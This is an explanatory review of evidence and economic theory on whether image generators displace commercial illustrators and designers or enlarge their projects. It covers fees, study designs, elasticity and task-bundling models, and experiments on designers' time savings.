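# Generative image tools in illustration and design: evidence on jobs, project scope and outsourcing

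## Illustration and design work, image generators, and what the studies measure

Commercial illustrators and graphic designers produce the pictures and layouts for books, magazines, packaging, advertising, games and websites. Since 2022, part of this work has been done by image generators such as Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion, which produce a picture from a written description or another picture. People in the trade and economists who study it disagree about the consequences. One possibility is displacement, a fall in paid human work because a tool, or a buyer using one, now does it. Another is that artists and clients use the saved time for larger and more ambitious projects, so that roughly as many people stay in work. Both can happen at once in different parts of the trade, and offshoring (buying work from people or firms in a lower-wage country) complicates either outcome. Interpreting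 the evidence requires knowing who makes these images and how they earn, when the tools arrived, and what each study counted.

### Who makes commercial images, and how they earn

Graphic designers are the largest group of salaried designers. Data USA's *Graphic designers* puts the American workforce at about 278,000 in 2024. MyFuture's *Graphic Designers*, a careers page, reports that 63 per cent of graphic designers work in private firms and 23 per cent are self-employed. A salaried design job bundles several tasks, including making pictures, layout, choosing typefaces, talking to clients and preparing files for the printer. An image generator therefore takes over part of the job, and the employer decides what to do with the hours it frees.

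Illustrators are harder to count. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Craft and Fine Artists*, puts them in one category with painters and sculptors, so steady sales of paintings could hide a slump in book illustration. That category held 28,900 jobs in 2025 at a median wage of $55,490, compared with $62,960 for graphic designers. In the wider group of craft and fine artists, 58 per cent are self-employed and many have a second job, so an illustrator who loses half her clients may still be recorded as a self-employed artist.

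Most freelance illustrators sell commissioned work: images made to order for a particular client. The client usually pays for a licence to use the picture, so the fee depends on where the picture will appear, in which countries and for how long. An undated talk to a local illustrators' group, written up in Brighton Illustrators' *Derek Brazell's Advice on Fees*, gave these British examples:

| Commission | Licence | Fee |
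|---|---|---|
| Consumer magazine, medium circulation, up to a quarter page | Not specified | £230–£250 |
| Adult fiction cover | UK and Commonwealth, period of copyright | £800–£1,000 |
| Advertising for a large snack company | UK, up to one year, all print and digital | £6,500–£7,000 |

The snack advertisement does not necessarily take anywhere near 28 times as long to draw as the magazine picture. When fees depend on how the picture is used, a tool that halves the drawing time does not automatically halve the price. Other buyers pay by the piece. The board game publisher Stonemaier Games offers a flat rate per illustration, and only occasionally a royalty, because its margins are tight.

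Stock contributors make finished images that a catalogue licenses to any buyer, and receive a share of each fee. AIGA's *Use of illustrations* (2024), a guide from the American professional association for design, presents licensing existing art as the option for a designer who cannot commission something unique. Stock images were thus a cheap substitute for commissioned work long before image generators, which now compete with both.

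Online illustrators often post pictures for free to gather an audience, then sell monthly subscriptions, paid requests or printed books. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied illustrators who work this way on Pixiv, a Japanese platform for anime- and manga-style art. Few sell visibly there. Only about 2 per cent of illustrators active before the tool's launch attached commercial links to more than half of their posts.

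Subcontracted studios take on whole packages of work, such as the backgrounds for an animated series or the character art for a game. The buyer pays an agreed price for the package, and the studio pays its own staff. If the buyer cancels the contract, the buyer's headcount does not change. If the studio is abroad, the lost jobs appear in another country's statistics or are not recorded at all.

### From brief to final file

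A commission begins with a brief. In its *commissioning guidelines*, Illustrators Australia asks the client to write down the subject, the preferred medium, the number and type of illustrations, the dimensions and file format, the deadline and the intended use. If an agent represents the illustrator, the agent quotes a price and manages the exchange.

The illustrator then works in rounds. City Tech's *Illustration Process* (2022), a set of teaching slides from a New York college, describes the sequence. The illustrator makes many thumbnail sketches, develops a few of them and shows them to the art director, who is responsible for the look of the publication or campaign. After the art director comments, the illustrator makes a more detailed drawing of the chosen idea, and starts the final art only once the two agree on that drawing. *A Guide to Commissioning Illustration*, from the London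 agency Dutch Uncle, condenses this into sketch, refined sketch and final artwork.

Contracts tie payment to these rounds. Under a standard agreement from the Association of Illustrators, the British trade body, a client who rejects the artwork owes 25 per cent of the agreed fee at the first stage and 50 per cent at the second. Stonemaier Games includes up to two stages of revision in its flat rate and agrees to additional fees for further stages.

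An image generator can be used at any of these stages, and its effect on jobs depends on which one. An illustrator may use it to explore ideas at the thumbnail stage, which saves her time without reducing the commission. A client may generate a rough and attach it to the brief, which replaces some of the conceptual work the illustrator would have been paid for. Or the client may generate the final picture and hire no one. AIGA tells buyers that it is inappropriate to ask for original sketches without paying for them. A client with an image generator can now look at fifty speculative sketches at almost no cost before deciding whether to hire anyone.

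### The tools and their dates

Most studies compare what happened before and after the release of a tool. OpenAI released the first DALL-E in January 2021, but the labour studies start with its successor, DALL-E 2, in April 2022. Midjourney followed in July 2022. In August, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model that other companies could build on. One of them, Anlatan, launched the NovelAI image generator on 3 October 2022, which specialised in anime and manga pictures and cost as little as $10 a month. On 25 March 2025 OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and its chief executive reported a million new users in one hour.

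The best date to treat as the arrival of image generators depends on the market. Kim and colleagues found 359,701 Pixiv posts tagged NovelAI, against 11,617 for Midjourney and 10,577 for DALL-E, so October 2022 is the best date for manga-style art. The spring and summer of 2022 suit general design work better. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, used those earlier releases to study freelancers on Upwork, a large online marketplace for short contracts. Clients in both markets did not all change their habits on launch day, so a study that follows workers for only a few months afterwards mostly captures the early adopters.

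The image tools of 2022 could not draw the same thing twice, which shaped both how people used them and the research on them. Kim and colleagues show two pictures made from the same prompt in which the clothing and the hardware on a guitar differ. This inconsistency hardly matters in a single illustration, but it ruins a comic, where a character has to keep the same hair and jacket from panel to panel.

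Current tools are much better at this. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) describes a model that keeps characters, products and brand details consistent through rounds of editing. According to Gangwar's *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (2026), Google's Nano Banana 2.1 renders lettering more accurately and makes fewer unrequested changes. Video tools have also improved. ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) describes a model that generates 30-second clips with sound and accepts up to 30 reference images.

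Most published estimates predate all of this. The Upwork data end in April 2023 and the Pixiv analysis in March 2023, so both cover the first months, when the tools were much weaker. A small effect in that period is poor evidence that the effect is small now.

### Five outcomes that can move apart

Public debate tends to ask whether AI is "taking jobs", which conflates at least five quantities. Headcount is the number of people employed or regularly hired. Hours are how long they work. Prices and earnings are what a client pays for an image and what an artist takes home over a month or a year. The number of commissions is how many separate orders clients place. Project scope is the number, variety and complexity of the images or tasks in one project.

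No single source covers all five. Hui and colleagues observed how many jobs a freelancer started each month, how much she earned, and whether she found any work. They could not use hours, which Upwork records only for hourly contracts, and incompletely even then. They also could not see work outside the platform. Headcount means little in such a market, since the average freelancer in their data started one job every two or three months and earned around $200 a month. Kim and colleagues counted uploads and bookmarks, which don't measure jobs or earnings, although a creator who loses viewers has fewer people to sell subscriptions to.

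A hypothetical example shows how much the measures can differ. A design studio employs six people and buys 40 spot illustrations a month, at £250 each, from eight freelancers who supply five apiece. It then gives its staff an image generator. They produce 25 of the 40 illustrations themselves, in time they used to spend searching stock catalogues and retouching, and the studio buys the other 15 from three of the freelancers.

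The studio's clients still receive 40 pictures, and its six employees work the same hours for the same pay, so a payroll survey would show no change. The eight freelancers have together lost 25 commissions and £6,250 a month, and five of them no longer get any work from the studio. If the studio had spread the remaining 15 pictures across all eight, they would all still have work from it, but their total loss of income would have been the same.

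The studio might instead keep buying its 40 pictures and use the generator to offer each client an animated version as well. Project scope would then grow without anyone losing work. The payroll alone would not show which of the two cases had occurred.

Freelance work is also likely to change sooner than staff employment. A client who wants fewer pictures from a freelancer can just not place the next order, whereas laying off an employee requires a notice period and often a severance payment. Hui and colleagues chose Upwork partly because contracts there are short and employers renegotiate them often, so an effect may be visible there before it reaches full-time jobs.

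### Exposure

Many widely quoted figures about AI and jobs come from exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist. Researchers typically break the occupation into tasks, have experts or a language model rate each task, and add up the ratings. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, reviewed these measures and objected that they capture whether automating a task is feasible but ignore the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that decide whether and how fast anyone does it. Because scores are assigned to whole occupations, an illustrator whose publisher refuses generated pictures has the same score as one whose clients have all left.

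Exposure scores are still useful as one way to choose comparison groups. A researcher who wants to know whether AI has changed anything needs one group that it should have affected strongly and another that it should have affected less.

### Difference-in-differences

The commonest way of comparing two such groups is difference-in-differences. It sets the change in an affected group against the change in a similar unaffected group over the same period. Take some invented figures for the average number of jobs per freelancer in the six months before and after the release of an image generator:

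| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrators | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| Web developers | 8 | 7 | −1 |

Illustrators went from 10 jobs each to 7. Web developers, who don't sell pictures, went from 8 to 7, perhaps because the economy slowed or the marketplace raised its charges. Without the tool, illustrators would presumably have lost one job each as well, so the estimated effect of the tool is (7 − 10) − (7 − 8) = −2 jobs per illustrator. The two groups need not start at the same level, but the estimate assumes they would have changed by the same amount without the tool.

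That assumption fails if the groups were already diverging. If illustrators had been losing one job relative to web developers every six months since 2020, one of the two jobs in the estimate would be due to that earlier decline and only the other to the tool. Researchers check for this by plotting the gap between the groups over the months before the release. Kim and colleagues, who compared illustrators with comic artists, did so for the eight months before NovelAI's launch and found no significant difference in the two groups' upload trends. This is reassuring, but it cannot rule out another shock that may have hit illustrators in the same autumn.

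The other weak point is that the release may also affect the comparison group. If AI caused the web developers' lost job, for example because coding assistants arrived in the same months, then illustrators lost three jobs to image generators and the estimate of two is too low. The estimate could also be too high, because clients who save money on pictures might spend it on their websites. That would raise the developers' figures and make the illustrators' loss look larger than it was.

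Comic artists were a sensible comparison group in 2022 because image generators were bad at comics. In November of that year, about 22 per cent of new illustration posts on Pixiv were AI-generated, against 4 per cent of comic posts. The two groups overlapped, however, since illustrations made up more than 40 per cent of the output of about a fifth of the comic artists. If NovelAI discouraged these artists too, the estimate understates its effect on illustrators. The same comparison would be much harder to defend today because there are now tools that keep a character consistent from one picture to the next.

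## Economic theory: when cheaper images reduce employment and when they enlarge projects

Comparing groups of workers can establish that illustrators lost work after a tool came out. It cannot explain why a tool that halves drawing time would cost jobs in one trade and lead to bigger projects in another. Any explanation has to respect an identity that is true by definition:

workers = projects × images per project × share of images made by hired artists × hours per image ÷ hours per worker

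"Hired artists" here means anyone a client or studio pays to make pictures, on staff or freelance. The share falls below one when clients generate some images themselves or license them from a catalogue.

### Working through the identity

Suppose clients order 100 projects a year with 10 images each. Hired artists make all the images, each image takes 8 hours, and each artist works 1,600 hours a year. The work takes 8,000 hours a year, which requires 5 artists. An image generator then halves the time per image. Clients respond by asking for 15 images per project, but also start making a fifth of the images themselves.

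| | Before | After | Scope needed to keep all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects a year | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Images per project | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Share made by hired artists | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Hours per image | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Hours per worker | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Workers | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Projects have grown by half, from 10 images to 15, but two of the five artists are still out of work. Keeping all five employed would take 25 images per project, or about 167 projects a year at 15 images each. If clients had not taken a fifth of the images in-house, 20 images per project would have been enough.

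All five could also stay and each work 960 hours a year instead of 1,600. Headcount would then not change, but paid hours would fall by 40 per cent. This is more likely among freelancers, who respond to a bad year by working less, than in a studio with full-time contracts.

The identity is true by definition, so it does not explain why scope would rise to 15 rather than 25. Its terms also affect one another, since fewer hours per image usually mean a lower price, which may bring in more orders. Most of the disagreement about employment is over how many more orders a lower price brings in.

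### How strongly demand has to respond

In the simplest market, artists' time is the only cost of an image, competition forces sellers to pass any savings on to buyers in full, and hired artists still make every image. If a tool cuts the hours per image by a share g, the price falls to (1 − g) times its old level. For example, if g = 0.5, an image takes half as long to make and its price halves.

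Let ε stand for the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. If ε stays constant along the way, the number of images sold grows by a factor of (1 − g)^(−ε). Each of those images needs only (1 − g) times the old hours. Employment therefore changes by the product of the two:

employment factor = (1 − g)^(−ε) × (1 − g) = (1 − g)^(1 − ε)

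For a tool that halves the hours:

| Elasticity ε | Images sold, relative to before | Employment factor | Five workers become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 7.1 |

Cheaper images reduce employment when the price elasticity of demand, ε, is below one and increase it when ε is above one. In this market, everything clients spend on images pays for artists' time, so at a given hourly wage employment can grow only if clients' total spending grows. An art director who always spends all of a fixed budget has an elasticity of exactly one. If the price of pictures halves, she buys twice as many, and the same number of people are employed to draw them.

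Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derived this condition for manufacturing and used it to explain why mechanisation first created jobs in cotton, steel and car making and later destroyed them. Output per hour in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry hired more people. The mills that wove cotton and synthetic cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 by 2011.

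Bessen argues that the elasticity of demand falls as people's wants are met. When cloth is expensive, people buy it only for the uses they value most, so a price cut leads them to buy it for many others, such as a second set of clothes or curtains. Once they have cloth for nearly everything they want, a further cut changes little. His rough estimates of the elasticity fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars.

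Different parts of the image trade are plausibly at different points on that path. A self-published novelist who would pay £100 for a cover but not £800 has the kind of unmet demand Bessen describes, as does the maker of a forty-card tabletop game who can afford only six pictures. A magazine with a fixed number of pages is closer to a saturated market, since it has no room for a second opening illustration, however cheap.

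Two assumptions limit how well the cotton example applies to illustration. Bessen notes that his demand model works only if cloth has no close substitute, or if the price of any substitute changes little. Generated pictures are a close substitute for an illustrator's work, and their price collapsed in 2022. He also assumes that technology helps workers produce more rather than replacing them. If machines replace workers completely, which is a hired share of zero in the identity, he says demand for the product no longer affects their employment.

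### When art is one cost among several

Few buyers want pictures for their own sake. They want a game, a film or an advertising campaign, and art makes up only part of its price. Call that part s, measured before the tool arrives. If the cost of the art falls by g, the price of the whole project falls by only sg. Keep the number of images per project fixed for the moment. The employment factor becomes:

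(1 − g) × (1 − sg)^(−ε)

With s = 0.4 and g = 0.5, the project gets 20 per cent cheaper while each project needs half as many artist hours. Sales of projects would have to double to keep everyone employed, and a 20 per cent price cut doubles sales only if the elasticity is about 3.1. The smaller the art share, the worse this gets:

| Art's share of the price | Break-even elasticity when hours halve | Change in employment if ε = 1.5 |
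|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | +41% |
| 70% | 1.6 | −5% |
| 40% | 3.1 | −30% |
| 20% | 6.6 | −41% |
| 10% | 13.5 | −46% |

With a demand elasticity of 1.5, cheaper art creates jobs when art is the whole product but eliminates nearly a third of them when art is 40 per cent of the cost. Games also require spending on programming, sound, testing and marketing, films on a cast and crew, and advertising campaigns on the space where the picture appears. Cheaper drawing therefore barely lowers their prices, and a studio that expects to sell many more games because its concept art costs half as much is probably mistaken. Picture books and art prints are more likely to gain sales, because the picture is more of what the buyer pays for.

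That calculation assumes other costs stay the same, which is unlikely now that AI also does much of the programming. If the project's other costs also fell by 30 per cent, its price would fall by 38 per cent instead of 20, and the break-even elasticity would drop from 3.1 to about 1.5. So artists' jobs may depend partly on the cost of programming.

### Letting projects grow

Optimists expect studios to put more art into each project when art gets cheaper, but assuming a fixed number of images per project rules this out. Whether studios do so depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily a producer shifts towards an input that has become cheaper. If images become one per cent cheaper relative to everything else, the ratio of images to other work rises by σ per cent.

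For small changes, each one per cent fall in the cost of making an image raises the number of projects by about sε per cent and the number of images per project by about (1 − s)σ per cent. Employment grows if these two terms of the identity add up to more than one. With s = 0.4 and ε = 1.5 again, projects rise by 0.6 per cent. If σ is 0.5, images per project rise by 0.3 per cent, so the total is 0.9 and employment falls slightly. If σ is 0.7, the total is 1.02 and employment grows very slightly.

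When σ is below one, images and other work are complements, meaning that the project needs both and more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A card game with forty cards needs forty pictures, and a forty-first is useless until somebody designs another card. In a mobile game built around its pictures, new costumes and backgrounds can substitute for new levels, so σ may well be above one.

*The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) reaches a similar result for how a single worker divides her day. A worker who becomes more productive at one task gives it a larger share of her time only if σ is above one. If the tasks are complements, she finishes the improved task sooner and spends the time saved on the others. An in-house designer with an image generator might therefore spend less of her week on pictures and more on layout and clients, even though she produces more pictures. She would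 keep her job, but the extra pictures would create no work for an illustrator.

Stock images need a separate model because licensing a finished picture again takes no extra drawing time. The model must include how buyers search and who adds images to the catalogue.

### Who keeps the saving

All of this assumes full pass-through, meaning that buyers receive the entire cost saving as a lower price. Illustration fees often depend on how the image is used, so a publisher may still pay £800 for a cover that now takes half as long to draw. If only a fraction φ of the saving reaches the buyer, the price falls by φg. When art is the whole product, hours halve and φ = 0.5, the price falls by a quarter and the break-even elasticity rises from 1 to 2.4. At an elasticity of 1.5, employment measured in full-time workers then falls by 23 per cent, whereas with full pass-through it would grow by 41 per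 cent.

Partial pass-through can, however, benefit some illustrators. A freelancer who keeps her £800 fee and works half the hours doubles her hourly income. The same illustrators can keep filling the same commissions, so headcount and annual earnings need not fall. Competition threatens this arrangement. Illustrators with spare time look for more commissions, some offer lower fees to get them, and clients who know how long the work now takes start asking for discounts.

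A salaried artist is in a weaker position because her studio decides what happens to the saving from cheaper images. If the studio still charges the old price, it keeps the saving and can pay her more, give her other work or manage with fewer people. If it lowers its price to a game publisher but the publisher doesn't lower the price of the game, the publisher keeps the saving and game sales don't rise. Final customers respond only if every seller in the chain passes on some of the saving. If three successive sellers each pass on 80 per cent of the saving they receive, about half of it reaches the final customer.

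Pass-through can also take the form of a larger project. A studio that charges the old price for an animated series but delivers twice as many backgrounds has halved the price per background. A researcher who looked only at project prices would miss this cut and wrongly conclude that the studio had kept the savings.

### Displacement and new tasks

The elasticity calculations treat "making an image" as one activity that gets faster. Task models divide production into separate activities, each performed by people or machines. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) distinguish three effects. The displacement effect occurs when automation moves tasks from workers to machines. The productivity effect occurs when automation makes production cheaper, which raises output and therefore the demand for people in the remaining tasks. The reinstatement effect occurs when new tasks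 that people do better than machines bring labour back into production.

The model tracks the effects of automation through the wage bill, which equals value added (roughly, sales minus bought-in materials and services) times the share of it that goes to workers. Suppose a studio has value added of £500,000 and pays 60 per cent of it, £300,000, to its artists. If automation cuts their share to 45 per cent, value added must reach about £667,000 before the artists as a group earn £300,000 again. In the model, automation always reduces the workers' share, but their total pay falls only if value added grows too little to make up for it.

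Growth depends on how much money the automation saves, so Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that the greater danger to labour comes from mediocre technology. Such "so-so" technology, as they call it, is just good enough to replace a worker but saves little. Suppose a magazine replaces a £240 spot illustration with a generated one that costs £200 in subscriptions and staff time. The illustrator loses the whole fee, while the magazine has £40 to spend on something else. Savings are also small where the replaced workers were already cheap, which matters when the alternative to the tool is an offshore studio.

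New tasks can offset the loss of work to automation. For image makers, these could include correcting generated pictures, keeping a character consistent across a campaign, or training a model on a publisher's house style, but there may not be enough of them. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that in the United States between 1947 and 1987, displacement by automation reduced labour demand by 0.48 per cent a year, while new tasks raised it by 0.47 per cent. Between 1987 and 2017, the figures were 0.70 and 0.35 per cent. They inferred both effects from shifts in labour's share of income across whole industries, without observing individual tasks. The estimates are therefore a reason not to assume that new tasks will make up for lost ones, but they can't be used to predict how many will appear in illustration. The new tasks may also go to different people from those who lost the old ones.

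These models compare a settled state before the technology with one after it. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, they leave out the unemployment, mismatched skills and slow job changes in between. An illustrator who needs three years to rebuild her client list loses income during that time, even if the trade ends up as large as it was before.

### When a task can leave the job

A task model shows which tasks a machine could take over, but clients and employers pay for jobs, which combine many tasks. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) model a job with two tasks and ask how hard they are to separate. In a weak bundle, the tasks are easy to separate, so the AI takes one and the worker is left with the other. Workers lose out if demand for the product is inelastic enough. In a strong bundle, the worker still does both tasks, but the AI makes her better at the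 job and she keeps more of the revenue.

*The task is not the job*, Garicano's essay in the newsletter Silicon Continent, gives three traits that make a bundle of tasks strong, and each has a counterpart in illustration. The first is unpredictable demand. A request to "make the dog friendlier" may mean that the client dislikes the entire concept, and only someone who can handle both problems is useful. The second is spillover between tasks, as when a designer chooses a better picture because they sat through the client meeting. The third is the difficulty of telling whose contribution went wrong, which is why a publisher facing a copyright claim wants a person who answers for the whole image.

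A quarter-page spot illustration can be made from a standard written brief, separately from the client's other work. This makes it easy to hire a freelancer for the job and about as easy to use an image generator instead. A designer's job is much harder to divide into separate tasks when it includes handling a brand's packaging, dealing with the printer and resolving disagreements with the marketing department.

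In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) allows the boundaries between jobs to change. In his model, a job's wage reflects its most expert task, so having an expert do simple work is wasteful. But splitting the work means the next person has to reconstruct what the previous one was thinking. A machine with standardised interfaces splits jobs, while one that works well only when its user knows the context tends to widen that user's job. An image generator can be either. A client who types a sentence and accepts the result is using a standardised interface, while an art director who steers fifty variations towards a look agreed months ago is using context that nobody else has.

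Gans also shows that a strong bundle can protect the senior job while the junior one disappears. For example, an art director who used to send rough ideas to an assistant might now generate them herself. Her job has grown, and the project may well have grown too, but the assistant's position no longer exists. A study that interviewed only art directors would miss that loss.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which the order of the steps also matters. AI can carry out several consecutive steps, a "chain", with a person checking only the final output. As a result, AI can take over steps even where people are better at them.

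A generator can take over a task that an illustrator does faster if giving her the task would require an extra check. In an invented example, an illustrator needs 60 minutes to compose a picture and 15 to colour it. A generator takes negligible time to run, but someone has to spend 10 minutes checking each attempt and start again if it fails. It gets the composition right in 80 per cent of attempts, so composing takes 12.5 minutes on average. It gets the colouring right in only half, so colouring takes 20 minutes on average, longer than the illustrator needs. If the generator composes and the illustrator colours, the average total is 27.5 minutes. If the generator does both in one go, it succeeds in 40 per cent of attempts, and the average total falls to 25 minutes because the composition no longer needs a separate check.

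In a traditional commission, the client checks sketches before the artist makes the final art, because final art is expensive to redo. If a finished picture costs almost nothing to produce, the client may prefer to skip the sketches and reject finished pictures until one is right.

Demirer and colleagues tested the chaining idea on records of how people use the chatbot Claude. Steps done with AI clustered together, but the average run was only 1.45 steps long. The data cover occupations in general and a tool used mostly through text, so they lend the mechanism some support but don't show that it operates in illustration. The model also implies that better AI may change little for a while and then reorganise the work abruptly once a longer chain becomes reliable enough. Demirer and colleagues don't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower. AI lowers the skill that a broad job requires,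 which favours fewer and broader jobs, but it can also make hand-offs easier, which favours more and narrower ones.

### Why pay and headcount can move in opposite directions

The effect of automation on pay depends on which tasks remain. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) argue that automation lowers wages when it removes the parts of a job that require expertise, and that employment then tends to rise because more people can do what is left. If an image generator does the drawing, people who cannot draw can sell illustrations, so there could be more illustrators, each earning less. If it removes only routine tasks, such as cutting out backgrounds, the remaining illustrators are more specialised and better paid, but there may be fewer of them.

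According to Silicon Continent, employment of travel agents in the United States is more than 60 per cent below its peak around 2000, because online booking took over the routine part of the work. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 per cent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 per cent in 2025, as the remaining agents moved into planned and luxury travel. A survey of the remaining agents' incomes would therefore have missed the job losses.

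*O-Ring Automation*, by Gans and Goldfarb, offers a reason for the survivors' higher pay. In its model, a project's quality is the product of the qualities of its tasks, so one badly done task lowers the quality of the whole project. When a tool takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the rest. Suppose a designer divides her day equally among four tasks, and the quality of each rises in proportion to the time she spends on it. If a tool takes one task, she has a third more time for each of the other three, and their combined quality rises by a factor of (4/3)³, or about 2.4. The project improves even if the tool does its task a little less than half as well as she did. Extra time surely brings smaller gains in real design work, but the direction of the effect is plausible. A project can therefore become "more ambitious" through higher quality, even if it contains no more images.

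Workers gain from automation only if they have other tasks left to concentrate on. Imas stresses in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that firms have the most to gain from automating narrow jobs, because automating the last human task eliminates the whole salary. A designer with eight tasks is therefore safer than a background painter with one. In Freund and Mann's *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (2026), the tasks that remain after automation count for more, so two people with the same job title can fare differently depending on their strengths. An illustrator whose clients value her ideas may gain from the same tool that harms a colleague known for immaculate rendering.

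How much a fall in demand lowers pay rather than headcount depends on how easily workers can change occupation. Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, therefore include this ease of movement in their model, alongside the elasticities of substitution and final demand. When fees drop, illustrators who can move into teaching or interface design will leave, which reduces headcount, while those who can't or won't move will stay and accept lower pay.

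### The case for displacement

The pessimists' best argument is that even if clients want more pictures, artists will not make the extra ones. Once an image costs a few pence, the cheapest way to enlarge a project is to generate the additions. A game that had 10 commissioned pictures might end up with 100, of which artists make 5. The project would have ten times as many pictures but half as many commissions, and any time artists saved on the remaining 5 would reduce their work further.

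The other conditions also suggest that cheaper images will reduce employment in much of commercial illustration. Art is often a small part of the final price of a game or film, so making it cheaper leads to few extra sales. The brief makes the picture easy to separate from the client's other work. Lower fees could attract new clients, but fees do not always fall, and when they do, it is partly because a nearly free substitute is available.

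Evidence against this view would be a trade where clients use generators heavily and each image takes far fewer hours, but paid artists' total hours hold up over several years compared with similar trades that use the tools less. The total would have to include artists abroad, since work that moves to another country still exists. Stable headcount in a few studios would be weaker evidence, because studios can keep their staff while freelancers lose commissions.

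### The case for larger projects

Optimists can reply that clients have always wanted more art than they could afford, and that budgets, more often than a lack of ideas, limit the number of pictures in a game or book. Competition also raises the standard, because a game with six pictures looks worse once a rival publisher illustrates every card. On this account, clients spend their savings on more art to avoid losing customers, and total spending on art stays the same or grows.

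According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), cheaper production raises demand for an occupation when demand for its whole bundle of tasks is elastic and technology is a poor substitute for the people who do it. The second condition depends on the strong bundles described above. If a hundred pictures have to look as though they belong to one world, somebody has to decide what that world looks like, and larger projects need more of this direction. Artists would spend less of their time drawing and more of it directing, but clients would still pay for that time.

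This argument combines two claims, that projects grow and that their growth keeps artists in work, and either could be wrong on its own. The first is wrong if clients who adopt generators don't order more images, more variety or more complex work, while artist hours per project fall. The second is wrong if projects do grow but total paid artist hours across all projects still fall. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) begins to measure the mix of tasks in freelance job postings, which bears on the first claim. Testing the second also requires data on hours, since in the example of the five artists, two were left without work even though projects became 50% larger.

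## Experiments on time saved and quality

The employment calculations above mostly assumed a tool that halves the hours an image takes. Of the two randomised trials closest to the trade, however, one found that working designers saved at most 17 per cent of their time, and the other found that they took longer with the tool than without it.

### Trials with working designers

In *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process*, Hou, Wang and colleagues asked 120 people employed in graphic or visual design to each make an advertisement for a farm product from a low-income rural area. The work had an idea stage followed by an execution stage. The researchers randomly gave designers access to Midjourney 6.1 for the first stage, the second, both or neither. Three design professionals scored the work from each stage for novelty, relevance and complexity on seven-point scales.

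Designers who had Midjourney for the ideas stage spent about 12 minutes longer on it than the control group and scored at least 2.6 points higher for novelty. They tried 3.7 ideas on average instead of 1.9, though nearly everyone took only one forward. The control group then closed part of the gap by improving more during execution. Over both stages combined, designers who used the tool only for ideas finished about 1.6 points ahead on novelty. Those who used it only for execution took about 15 minutes longer than the control group, with no significant gain on any of the three scores.

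An earlier experiment with 192 students and a much older model, Stable Diffusion 1.1, suggests that the effect depends on design training. When students from other subjects used the generator for execution, their scores rose and they did not take significantly longer. Design students took 57 per cent longer, and their scores did not rise significantly. Hou and colleagues attribute this to "expertise fixation", meaning that trained designers have settled methods and spend time reworking generated material to fit them. In the screen recordings, professionals who had Midjourney only for execution made 16.3 additions and edits on average, against 13.0 in the control group. This fits that explanation, but it would also be expected if the designers simply needed more practice with the tool.

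Designers who took longer were also not necessarily working more slowly. The brief had no fixed end point, so a designer with a promising idea may have chosen to spend more time on it.

*Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by specifying the finished design in advance. All four researchers work for Figma, which makes the tool they tested. They asked 50 product designers and 50 product managers, who plan digital products but do less of the design work, to make three changes to a social media app: a dark colour scheme, a new menu item and a pop-up panel for comments. Half of each group could use Figma Make, which edits an interface from written instructions. A moderator stopped the timer once the design matched a reference picture.

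Among people who completed the tasks, those with the tool took about 20 per cent less time. Product managers saved about a third. Designers saved an estimated 7.5 minutes (17 per cent) in one statistical model, which is barely significant, and 3 minutes in the other, which is not significant. They clearly saved time (26 per cent) only on the comment panel, the longest task. The tasks were interface edits rather than pictures, and participants worked to a fixed target, so they could not produce a better design.

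Access to the tool raised the managers' chance of completing the comment panel by 38 percentage points. This matters for designers' jobs too, because a manager who can make such a change alone may stop sending it to a designer. Hired designers would then get a smaller share of the work, even if they became no faster.

### Advertising images

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, measured both images and text in the same task. They recruited 2,234 Americans through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and gave them 40 minutes to make as many good advertisements as they could for a think tank's annual report. Some worked with another person, and the rest worked with an AI agent built on GPT-4o that could chat, write copy, and choose or generate images.

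People working with the agent each submitted 50 per cent more ads than people working in pairs. But the totals per team work out at nearly six ads for one person with an agent and nearly eight for two people, so the agent added less volume than a second person would have. Nobody worked alone, so the experiment could not measure how many more ads a person makes with the agent than without it.

Independent raters scored text from human–AI teams 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale than text from human-only teams, but scored their images 0.14 points lower. The teams differed in who chose the picture and directed the generator. Both kinds of team could use DALL-E 3, so the scores do not compare generated pictures with handmade ones. Ju and Aral suggest that two people could discuss which image to use, and that the AI agent was a poor judge of what looks appealing. They then ran about 2,000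 of the ads on the social network X, where they were displayed some 4.9 million times. Ads from the two kinds of team did not differ significantly in clicks, cost per click or the time readers spent on the report.

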